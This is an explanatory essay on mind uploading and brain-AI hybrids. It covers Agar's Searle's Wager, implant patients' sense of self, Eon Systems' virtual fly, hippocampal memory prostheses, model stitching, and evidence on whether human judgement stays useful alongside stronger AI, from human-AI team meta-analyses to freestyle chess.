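Agar accepts that people might sensibly replace peripheral parts of their minds, such as those that process vision. He thinks they should stop well before the parts they consider essential to conscious thought, and he supports this with a bet he calls Searle's Wager, named after the philosopher John Searle, who argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding anything. Agar also defended the wager in his book *Humanity's End* (2010).

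Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Searle is right. Someone who replaces her brain then has an 80 percent chance of a vastly enhanced life and a 20 percent chance of death. If she declines, she is certain to live and can still have every enhancement that leaves her brain in place. Agar expects those to include a much longer and healthier life, so she would risk a lot by replacing her brain. He argues that the extra enhancements she could gain would be worth less to her than their size suggests, just as most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average.

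The conclusion depends heavily on how good the alternative is. Agar concedes that someone dying of cancer might reasonably take the bet. According to an article by the IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, the wager concerns copying a mind into a computer rather than replacing it gradually. But in his own paper, Agar applies it to the "decisive" replacement in a series, after which electronic circuits carry most of the person's psychology.

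The wager gives people who are already emulations little reason to refuse designed parts. If Searle is right, the accountant's emulation has no conscious life to lose, and if he is wrong, a designed module isn't dangerous merely because it is a program.

Agar's account of the decisive replacement raises a problem that does apply to her. Once most of a mind runs on improving technology, he writes, the remaining neurons become its adjuncts, and if Kurzweil is right about the pace of progress, they quickly become obsolete. A person who stopped there would have neurons that fell further behind the rest of the mind every year, and would therefore be under pressure to replace them too, even if no employer insisted on it.

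The accountant's tastes might push her the same way. Agar points out that a billionaire may find a million dollars hardly worth having, and that people who are already superintelligent would value further enhancement more than anyone does today. He uses this to argue that people can't decide from a standpoint they haven't reached. But it also suggests that a limit she sets before her first module may seem too cautious to her after the tenth.

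Kurzweil would presumably welcome this, since he thinks she survives the whole process. Someone who wants to stop halfway could arrange one of Bostrom's safety pacts in advance. Without one, Agar seems too confident that rational people will stop, because each further step could be rational for the person who takes it and still lead to a result that the person who began would have refused.

### What people with implants say

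Nobody has lived through anything like Dave's 100 months, but thousands of people have electronic devices in their brains, and researchers have asked some of them whether they feel changed. Most of these studies involve deep brain stimulators or predictive implants. The stimulators send electrical pulses into a particular brain region to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. The predictive implants record brain activity and warn people with epilepsy when a seizure is likely.

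Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the fifteen people in the first human trial of a predictive implant, five in person and one by email. The device learned each patient's brain patterns and showed warnings on a handheld unit. The interviewers asked open-ended questions and grouped the answers by theme.

Four of the six felt more confident or more in control. One of them, Patient 6, said the device had seemed alien at first but then "it became me", and that she had found herself with it. Patient 4 said the technology wasn't an integral part of them and mostly ignored the warnings. Patient 3 had never thought of herself as epileptic. The device kept beeping and showing red, which made her feel sick and different from everyone else all the time, and she became depressed again.

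These implants supplied information, as a tool does, without replacing any part of the brain. That was enough for one patient to feel that she had become herself and for another to feel that she had lost control of her life. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that six volunteers are too few to show how often either happens, and they count only two of the six as having had a changed sense of self. *Narrative Devices*, a later paper on neurotechnology and identity, criticizes their view of identity as too narrow.

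People interviewed about deep brain stimulation describe both experiences too. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports 21 interviews with six patients and five caregivers, held before surgery and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before their illness, though still far from the person they wanted to be. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, one patient cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted he was a person.

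How patients saw their illness before surgery seems to make a difference. Gilbert and colleagues mention a study of 17 people with stimulators in which those who had felt more alienated by their illness also felt more estranged from themselves afterwards. This estrangement could feel like a return to the old self or like a deterioration.

de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, asked 18 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder whether they had "changed as a person" after treatment with a stimulator. Some changes that patients don't want may still strike them as closer to who they really are, so asking whether they like a change doesn't reveal whether they think it is theirs. The researchers also point out how hard it is to isolate the device's effect. Patients had therapy alongside it, many took medication, and recovering from a severe illness would change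 most people however it came about.

Researchers disagree about how common personality changes are after deep brain stimulation. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* cites a review by Gilbert and colleagues in which 21 of 64 papers identified such changes, but the reviewers judged that only eight of those 21 offered significant evidence. It contrasts this with the overwhelming number of theoretical papers that warn about personality changes. These figures are counts of papers, so they don't mean that a third of patients change.

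Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that the alarm is exaggerated but don't think it should be dismissed. They doubt that the trials Gilbert's group asked for could show whether stimulation directly causes the changes. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, complain of a lack of randomised trials. The evidence has remained limited. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review of ten years of work, included 77 publications, of which 65 were opinion pieces or literature reviews, ten were interview studies and only two had quantitative data.

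The interviews support the growth view in one respect, because they show that some people can come to experience a machine in their heads as part of themselves. They can't show whether a person would survive much larger changes. Almost everyone would agree that Patient 3 and Patient 6 both survived, however different they felt. A hybrid whose modules had altered her judgement might also report that she had found herself even if her original self would have disagreed.

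### The person, her values and the human inheritance

Even if Kurzweil and Chalmers are right that the person survives, she may lose her values. Agar observes that most parents would find it as chilling to learn that they will stop caring about their children as to learn that they won't be able to protect them. A greatly enhanced accountant might keep every memory of her daughter and an unbroken stream of consciousness, yet lose interest in her.

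Her values could also outlast her. She could train a designed AI to look after her daughter and refuse bribes as she would have done, and then switch herself off. She would be dead, but her values would go on having effects in the world, perhaps more reliably than if she had lived on and changed.

The accountant's survival wouldn't guarantee that anything human lasted either. A frog is the same animal as the tadpole it grew from, but it is no longer a tadpole. In the same way, she might reach a wholly different architecture by steps that preserve her identity, as Chalmers allows, and Moravec could still be right that the result is not human. A future without her could also contain much that was inherited from humans, for example if generic emulations with human brain structure kept running after every copy of her was gone.

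Kurzweil tends to treat these outcomes as the same. In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), he writes that people will combine their knowledge, skills and personality quirks with the power of their machines. All of these traits could pass into a hybrid that has none of the brain's structure. They could also pass into a designed AI that had learned them from records, without anyone surviving.

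## Whether parts of a brain can be replaced by designed modules

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing Dave's brain with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did, and Bostrom imagines uploads trading modules built to a common standard. Neither philosopher had to explain how to make such parts fit. Engineers have now tried to do this on a small scale, with a simulated fly, rats, hospital patients and pairs of artificial networks. They have made much more progress on senses and movement than on memory, and have hardly begun on judgement.

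### What a replacement needs

To replace part of an emulated brain with a designed module, such as a faster digit-reader for an accountant, engineers need a boundary to cut at, preferably one that few signals cross. The optic nerve would be a good one, because it has only about a million fibres and nearly all its signals travel from the eye to the brain. Boundaries inside the cortex are worse because most regions there send signals back to the regions they receive them from, so a module has to send its neighbours the signals they need as well as use the ones it receives.

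The module also has to use the brain's code. When the accountant sees a 7, thousands of her neurons represent it together in a pattern of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Her experience has shaped that pattern, so a module fitted to her code would probably need a new translation before it worked in anyone else.

Even a good translation will be slightly wrong, so the brain and the module have to adjust to each other afterwards. Cochlear implants, which give deaf people some hearing, show how much this adjustment can achieve. An implant stimulates the hearing nerve through about two dozen electrodes at most, while a healthy nerve has roughly 30,000 fibres. Speech often sounds robotic or garbled at first, but many users understand it well after some months of practice, because their brains learn to interpret a signal that only roughly matches the nerve's normal code.

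Replacing part of a brain is in some ways easier in an emulation than in surgery. Engineers can record every signal that crosses a proposed cut, try a module for a minute, and put the old part back if it fails. But an emulated brain can adjust to a module only if it learns as a real brain does, and most current whole-brain models don't learn at all.

### A fly with designed legs

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that wants to emulate brains, released a video of a small hybrid. The hybrid is a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats.

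Eon Systems built its virtual fly mostly from other people's published work. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the brain is a model by Philip Shiu and his colleagues with about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections. The body is NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and runs in a physics simulator. Its separate vision network supplies the brain model with visual signals, and engineers trained its leg controllers to imitate how real flies walk.

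The program repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. Whatever the virtual body touches or tastes activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from a fly's brain towards its body, and converts their activity into simple instructions for the controllers. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses. Eon Systems concedes that a 15-millisecond interval may be too slow for some behaviours.

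A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon uses a handful of them, and its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects the body, such as how much a given firing rate turns the fly.

| Behaviour | What the brain model does | What the designed parts do |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | One type of descending neuron sets the forward speed | Controllers coordinate the six legs and every joint |
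| Turning | Two types of descending neuron steer | Controllers change the steps to make the turn |
| Grooming | Virtual dust activates touch neurons, which activate the neurons that trigger grooming | Controllers carry out the brushing movements |
| Feeding | Taste neurons activate a motor neuron for the mouthpart | The body model extends the mouthpart |
| Seeing | Receives activity from the visual network, with little effect on behaviour | The visual network computes that activity |

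So the emulated part chooses among a few actions and the designed parts perform them. Hanson expects roughly this division of labour in human hybrids, with an old brain at the core and newer parts around it. But choosing between walking and grooming is much simpler than the decisions a human core would make, like whether to approve a builder's accounts.

Eon Systems acknowledges that its model neurons leave out the shapes of real cells and most of their chemistry. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are also largely missing, so the virtual fly's response to sugar can't weaken after a meal as a real fly's does. The company describes the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" and says its results don't prove that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

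### How much of the behaviour is the fly's

In a less careful announcement, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and had privately advised Eon, replied that his most important advice had been not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

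In a longer statement on X, Hayworth called the video misleading. He wrote that the main thing neuroscientists lack is a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, electrically and chemically, and that completing one will take years and possibly decades. He argued that in a true upload, all of the more than 100,000 neurons would behave as they do in a real fly doing the same activity. He has no doubt that somebody will eventually achieve this.

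Hayworth mainly objects to the word "upload", and Eon's own account supports most of his technical points. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) raises a problem that matters more for hybrids. The controllers can already produce walking, grooming and feeding, so almost any signal that triggers the right one at the right time will produce fly-like behavior. A script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model, and the video would look much the same.

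Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point in *The digital sphinx* (2026) by attaching a model of a roundworm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network, by trial and reward, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The combination walked, although the worm's brain had never controlled a leg. Only the artificial network learned, and the team suggested that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well as the worm's.

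They didn't test that, and reviewers at the journal eLife wanted them to. One reviewer noted that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the network may have reused that rhythm for walking. Behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight, might be much harder to produce from another animal's brain.

In The Transmitter's article *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might also produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon connected its model. The article says that Eon used reinforcement learning to connect the parts, but Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. If Eon's description is right, its fly has no trained network between brain and body that could compensate for a useless brain, and the comparison with the sphinx is weaker. The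 objection about the three-rule script still stands. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the fly isn't a full copy and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The brain model still has value. Before anyone gave it a body, it predicted the results of most of the experiments Shiu's group used to test it. The demonstration doesn't test it further. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* compares the body to an auto-correct that turns noisy signals into neat steps, and argues that researchers should check whether activity inside the model matches activity in a real fly.

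The same thing could happen in a human hybrid. An emulated accountant's audits might be excellent because her designed modules correct all her mistakes, in which case we could infer little about her own skill from them. Her employer could test this by replacing the emulated part with a scrambled copy and checking whether the audits got worse. Nobody has published that comparison for Eon's fly.

Researchers may also be able to replace the designed parts with emulated ones. About 15,000 neurons in a fly's ventral nerve cord, its version of a spinal cord, control the details of its leg movements, and Eon's brain model lacks them. Maps that include the cord now exist, such as the map of a male fly's nervous system in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulated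 fly wiring and found a circuit that could generate the rhythm of walking. A model of that circuit might one day do some of the work of Eon's trained controllers.

So far, though, the behavior has usually come more from training than from the connectome. People have connected fly connectomes to the video games Beat Saber and Doom and to a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained such a flexible network on top of the connectome that the connectome hardly mattered. Mineault considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

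### Predicting one part of the hippocampus from another

Memory prostheses work deeper inside the brain. The hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of facts and events, has an unusually convenient place for one, because signals pass from a region called CA3 to a neighbouring region called CA1. If the connection between them fails, a computer that can predict CA1's firing from CA3's most recent firing can send the predicted pattern to CA1 as small electrical pulses.

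Researchers fit the model to recordings from both regions. For each CA1 neuron, it calculates a running total:

w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + n(t)

Here *u* is the combined effect of recent spikes from the CA3 neurons, *a* is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own last spikes, and *n* is random noise. When *w* crosses a threshold, the model predicts a spike. The model is called "multi-input, multi-output" because it does this for many neurons at once. It doesn't represent what the memory is about.

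The closest experiment to a true replacement was done in rats. Theodore Berger's group used a chemical to damage the connection between CA3 and CA1, then bridged it with a chip running the model. *Memory Prosthesis* (2019), a review, reports that rats with the chip succeeded at a memory task more than 90 percent of the time, compared with less than 50 percent for damaged rats without it. The chip replaced only the connection between the two regions, not the regions themselves.

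In the first human trial, the model stimulated the hippocampus of eight patients with epilepsy or a brain injury while they tried to remember images. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* that memory improved by about 35 percent, but they warn that nobody has yet established how far the effect extends to more people or other tasks. They also note that direct stimulation of the hippocampus often makes memory worse when it doesn't follow the patient's own patterns. This suggests that the gain depended on the code and not simply on adding electricity.

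The device strengthened a pattern that these patients' own hippocampus was already producing, and nobody removed any part of their memory circuits. In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (2022), some of the same researchers write that a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus, because a badly diseased brain may have too little left to stimulate.

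In a later trial, described in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memories of particular kinds of thing. They worked with 14 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted to locate their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles while the researchers recorded from the hippocampus. For each patient and category, a program extracted a four-second pattern of activity and removed whatever it shared with the other categories. In a later session, the researchers stimulated the hippocampus with the matching pattern as each picture appeared, then tested which pictures the patient recognised.

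Memory changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category, and gains outnumbered losses by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, 37.9 percent of combinations changed, and gains outnumbered losses by more than four to one. These results are encouraging for treatment but poor for a replacement part, because most combinations showed no significant change and some patients remembered certain categories less well. Roeder and colleagues say the codes had low accuracy and hope better training pictures will improve it.

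Other recordings help explain why the code is hard to read. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) found that fine differences in spike timing carry more information about a remembered category than average firing rates do. *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* (2025) reports that only 37 of 626 recorded neurons responded selectively to particular characters in a film, and that a program's success at decoding memories depended little on whether its input included those neurons. The information seems to lie in patterns across many cells, most of which the electrodes miss.

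An emulation would solve the problem of missing cells, since engineers could read every cell in it. But if the emulation got the timing of spikes slightly wrong, a module trained on it would learn a slightly wrong code.

### When AI completes the brain's signal

Brain–computer interfaces replace the route from the brain to the muscles. Electrodes record brain activity while a paralysed person tries to move or speak, and software turns it into cursor movements or words. The signals are noisy, so developers increasingly add AI that guesses what the user means. In a few cases they have measured how much the AI contributes.

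In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee, Kao and colleagues at UCLA had users wear a cap of electrodes and steer a cursor to targets on a screen, while an AI copilot inferred where they were heading and helped move the cursor there. A participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the rate he managed without the copilot. With a copilot that could see the table, he also moved blocks with a robotic arm, which he couldn't do without it.

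By simple arithmetic, about three-quarters of his hits depended on the copilot. The copilot also needed his signals to identify the target he wanted, so three-quarters isn't its share of the work. When two parts multiply each other's effect, removing each in turn can show that both were necessary, but there is no obviously right way to divide the credit.

Speech interfaces also depend on AI, using software to convert brain activity into likely speech sounds and a language model to pick the most probable sentence. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles, and got 23.8 percent of the words wrong. When they processed the same recordings with a better language model, the error rate fell by about a quarter, to 17.4 percent.

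One man with ALS has used both kinds of system. His implant produced text that was about 97 percent correct when a language model chose the words. In a 2025 study, Wairagkar and colleagues turned his brain activity directly into a voice, without a language model, and listeners understood a little under 60 percent of the words. The tasks differed, so the language model doesn't account for the whole gap. The voice let him change his intonation and sing simple melodies, which text could not convey.

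A language model corrects errors by favouring what people usually say. That works well for a common sentence such as "the invoice is late", but less well for something nobody has said before. Some systems leave even more to the AI. Brad Smith, who has ALS and an implant made by the company Neuralink, has used a chatbot to write a list of possible replies in conversation, from which he chooses what to say.

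### Whether functions have places of their own

A designed part can replace a brain region cleanly only if the region does one job, and many regions seem to do several. Michael Anderson's *Neural Reuse* (2010) argues that evolution and learning keep putting old circuits to new uses. It reviews 1,469 brain-imaging experiments on eleven kinds of task, including vision, language, memory and reasoning, and finds that a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. Broca's area, known for its role in speech, also responds when people prepare movements or watch others move.

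If Anderson is right, engineers who replaced the brain regions the accountant uses for arithmetic might also damage her sense of space or her control of her fingers. They might not notice for months, because they would have tested the new part only on sums.

The figures may exaggerate the problem. Anderson divided the cortex into a few dozen large regions, so one region can contain two separate circuits. A region can also be active in a task without being necessary for it. Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues, who locate the language areas separately in each person, find that these areas respond strongly to sentences and very little to arithmetic or music. People who lose almost all their language after a stroke can sometimes still do sums and play chess. An emulation would allow finer cuts than a stroke makes, between individual neurons if necessary.

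The evidence from flies is also mixed. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a female fly's brain and nerve cord together and estimates how strongly each neuron influences the others. As The Transmitter reports in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, most neurons that control a body part get their strongest input from sensors in the same part. Weaker long-range connections link these local loops.

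A leg's control circuits are nearly ideal candidates for replacement because they form a tight loop with weak outside links. The central brain is a less suitable candidate, since its influence on movement looks weak and widely spread. Rachel Wilson, one of the project's leaders, calls it a mystery how the fly's cognitive regions affect behaviour as much as they do. These estimates of influence come from simulated signals on a wiring map, and experimenters still have to test them.

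People can live without large parts of their brains, though this doesn't necessarily show that those parts matter little. Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who, as children, had an entire hemisphere removed or disconnected to stop severe epilepsy. The remaining hemisphere contained the usual networks, organised much as in other people, but with more connections between them. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She didn't learn to walk until about seven and was unsteady, but she lived a fairly ordinary life.

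These cases show how well a young brain can reorganise around a missing part, but they don't show that the part normally does nothing. Age matters a great deal. Henry Molaison, known as H.M., was 27 when a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953. He lived another 55 years and never regained the ability to form lasting memories of events.

A brain that can adjust to losing a hemisphere could probably learn to use an imperfect module, as people learn to use cochlear implants. An emulation of a sixty-year-old would have much less of this flexibility, and one that didn't reproduce learning realistically would have none. In that case, engineers would have to get the module exactly right or train it to do all the adjusting.

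### Joining two networks with a trained layer

Machine-learning researchers have a direct test of whether two networks can work together, which they call model stitching. They take the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B and freeze both, so that neither can learn. Between them they put a small new layer *s* and train only that. For an input *x*, the combined network computes:

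output = B_late( s( A_early(x) ) )

If the result is nearly as accurate as the original networks, a simple translation was enough for B to use A's code. If accuracy falls sharply, either the two codes are too different for a simple layer to translate or A's code lacks something B needs.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak ran many such tests on image-recognition networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). Networks with the same architecture could often be joined with almost no loss of accuracy, even when one had learned from labelled pictures and the other without labels. They also found that early layers from a better-trained network could improve a weaker one. An upload would want a similar kind of module, one that developed elsewhere, works better than the part it replaces, and needs only a thin adapter.

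*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) showed that networks trained on quite different tasks can be stitched together successfully. A trained image classifier could even be fed from clusters of random noise, as long as each cluster corresponded to one label, because the adapter only had to learn which cluster went with which label. Brunton's sphinx is much the same case, with a worm instead of the noise. A successful join therefore shows that the receiving part can get what it needs for the task, but not that the two parts represent the world in similar ways.

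Brains add further difficulties. Stitching usually joins networks in which signals flow in one direction, while a cortical module would sit inside several loops, where a small error can feed back and grow. Training the adapter also requires examples with known answers. Engineers have millions of these for printed figures, but nobody has a reliable set for the accountant's sense that a client is lying.

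With an emulation, engineers could also use the old part's output as a training target. They could leave the old part running beside the new one and train the adapter until the rest of the brain receives the signals the old part would have sent. This could preserve a region's secondary functions as well as its main one, provided the training covered enough of the person's life, but distillation becomes much more demanding when it has to cover years. The new part would also reproduce the old part's mistakes. If the engineers want the new part to be better, they have to decide which differences are improvements, and they can't determine that by comparing it with the old part.

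### Which parts could go first

Sensory and motor parts are the best candidates for replacement. They tend to have narrow boundaries and testable outputs, and engineers know roughly what many of their signals mean. Cochlear implants already work at the edge of the auditory system. Carboncopies Foundation is strict about what counts as an emulation, but even it allows that some replacement of body control may be acceptable, while insisting that thought, memory and emotion matter too. The cerebellum is a harder case than its repetitive structure suggests. A person can live without one, as the woman born without a cerebellum shows, but damage to it in adults can also affect planning and mood, so a program that only smoothed the accountant's movements might leave something out.

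The difficulty of replacing memory tissue depends largely on whether engineers want to replace the machinery that stores new memories or the memories themselves. The connection from CA3 to CA1, two regions of the hippocampus, is a plausible place for a module, and the rat experiments show that a model can take over that connection for a simple task. But the patient H.M. kept many memories of his early life after losing most of his hippocampus, which suggests that older memories depend largely on other parts of the brain. A new hippocampus might help the accountant remember tomorrow's client. Her memory of the contractor who padded his invoices nine years ago is probably spread across her cortex, and engineers would have to copy what that tissue holds to replace it without losing the memory.

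Language looks more separable than Anderson's figures imply, and language models are an obvious source of replacement modules. Schrimpf, Fedorenko and colleagues found in 2021 that a simple mapping from a model's internal activity could predict much of the activity in people's language areas as they read. Later researchers traced much of the match to basic features such as sentence length and word position. Predicting a brain's activity is also easier than supplying signals it can use. A person given an early language module would probably speak fluently, but a little more like other people.

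Decision-making is the worst candidate for replacement. It draws on memory, emotion and attention at once, so it has no clean boundary. A bad replacement might also solve every test puzzle but make poor decisions in everyday life. In 1985 Eslinger and Damasio described a man, E.V.R., who had worked in accounts for a building firm until surgeons removed a tumour and part of his frontal lobes. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he went into business with a man his family distrusted, lost his savings, and could spend hours choosing a restaurant.

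That agrees with Hanson's guess that the most tangled networks will last longest. Being tangled protects them less than he might hope, though, because an employer can stop using a function without removing it. Eon's engineers left the fly's visual neurons in place but gave them almost nothing to do. The accountant's judgement could also go unused if a designed AI outside her head made the decisions and she only signed them.

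## Whether the human part stays useful as AI improves

Even if engineers never find a good substitute for the accountant's judgement, paying to keep it running makes sense for her employer only while her designed modules do better work with it than without it. All the evidence on how long that might last is indirect, because nobody has a human hybrid to upgrade. Researchers can study people who use AI as a separate tool, and systems that have already lost most of their original parts, such as old computer programs and mitochondria.

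### People working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well the two did it together, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, the teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

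When people were better than the AI at a task, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. When the task was a decision, with a fixed set of options, teams also did worse than the better of the two alone. They seemed to do better than either alone when creating something, such as a text or an image, but there were only 34 such comparisons and the gain could be due to chance.

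One experiment in the collection shows the division well because it used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 percent for people and 69 percent for the team. The AI was also right 73 percent of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the team 90 percent.

In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to overrule it. Hanson expects hybrids in which the old networks for attention and decision-making stay in charge. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, that human core would improve the work while it was the better judge, but would start to make it worse soon after the designed parts overtook it.

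*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments predate the leading language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories. But the pattern has held with newer AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone built a set of AI agents that find and analyse new experiments on people working with generative AI. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

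The researchers checked the new figure less carefully than the old one, since AI agents read the papers and the researchers audited only 30 at each stage. The agents also included only peer-reviewed papers, so the models in them are probably older than those now in use. If the models' age affects the figure, it should make people look more useful than they are today.

Some recent studies are more favorable to the human part. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people who answered questions with help from language models that could search documents did better than the models alone. But the largest model had 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science competition in which the strongest entries had AI agents writing routine code while people chose what to try next, and concludes that such collaboration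 can do better than either people or AI alone. The competition wasn't a controlled experiment, though, and the people who used AI this way may simply have been better data scientists.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which compared forecasts of how well new ventures would do, reports the least encouraging result. Adding the best human expert's forecasts to those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not make the model's forecasts more accurate, and no other pairing of a person with a model helped either. The study combined the forecasts only after each side had finished, so it can't show how well the expert and the model might have done if they had talked to each other.

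How the two sides divide the work may matter more than how good each is overall. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although the researchers warn that other features of those experiments might explain this. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments of that type. An accountant who interviews the client while her modules check the invoices might therefore stay useful for longer than one who reviews everything the modules do, as long as she is better at interviews than they are.

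### Chess players and their engines

Chess has the longest record of how human-machine partnerships fare after the machine becomes the stronger player. In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played in the first serious event in which both players could consult a computer. He recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he hoped for "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

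For some years he seemed to have found one. Entrants in a 2005 online "freestyle" tournament could use any help they liked. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with better machines, because they were unusually good at directing their programs. The same year a German correspondence player, Arno Nickel, beat the chess supercomputer Hydra with two wins and a draw in a match that lasted months.

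The advantage was probably smaller than these stories suggest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers playing alone. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their mistakes. So about ten years after Deep Blue's victory, people were improving their machines' play on only one of the two measures.

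Since then the clearest evidence has come from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, insists that the human still matters. His best example is a bishop move he prepared against a Russian champion. His engine rejected the move for days because it seemed to lose a piece. When he had the engine analyze the position four moves further on, it evaluated it as winning for him. He argues that players who follow the engine's first choice will never find such moves.

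But 119 of the 136 games in the final Edwards won were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17. Edwards took the title on a tiebreak. He has an obvious interest in believing that his own contribution decided it, and all his opponents were people with engines too, so the results don't show how an engine would have done alone. The draws don't prove that the humans were useless either, because two very strong sides usually draw at chess, which would hide a small advantage.

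Nobody seems to have published the results of a recent match between human-computer pairs and an unattended engine with the same hardware and time. We therefore don't know whether the pairs still win, but any advantage must be small. By Edwards's own account, the human now only chooses the type of position and tells the engine where to look again. Software could do at least the second of these by making the engine return to moves it had rejected.

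The accountant's human judgement could stay useful longer than a chess player's. Chess engines can improve by playing themselves millions of times because the rules never change and everyone agrees on who won. Fraud detection is harder to learn this way, because builders can invent new frauds and a fraud may go undiscovered for years. But the chess record suggests that her judgement will stay useful for only a limited time after machines take the lead.

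### Why an emulation could be a better partner

The people in these studies were biological and read the AI's advice on a screen. An emulated accountant would have advantages over them. Her employer could copy her after a good night's sleep, so that each copy started work rested and none had to check thousands of invoices while tired. The employer could also choose an excellent accountant to copy, whereas many experiments recruit crowdworkers, who gained less from AI than other participants in the 2026 analysis.

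A direct connection might help most, because it could fix the weighting problem. Suppose the accountant and a designed module both estimate how much money a client has hidden. Neither is biased and their errors are unrelated, but hers are typically three times as large. If the variance of the module's errors is 1, the variance of hers is 9. Taking a simple average of the two estimates gives a variance of:

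(1 + 9) / 4 = 2.5

That is much worse than the module alone. But if the hybrid weights each estimate by its reliability, which here means giving hers a tenth of the total weight, the variance becomes:

1 / (1/1 + 1/9) = 0.9

A weaker judge can still improve a stronger one's decisions if their judgments are weighted correctly. People are bad at setting these weights when they have the final say. Engineers could run copies of an emulated person through thousands of past cases, measure where the copies' hunches help, and set the weights accordingly.

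However, if her errors were ten times as large as the module's, even perfect weighting would reduce the variance by only 1 percent. The gain would also disappear if she and the module made the same mistakes often enough. In the first example, a correlation of one-third between their errors would make her best weight zero. A module that learned accounting from human writing might well make errors that correlate this strongly with hers.

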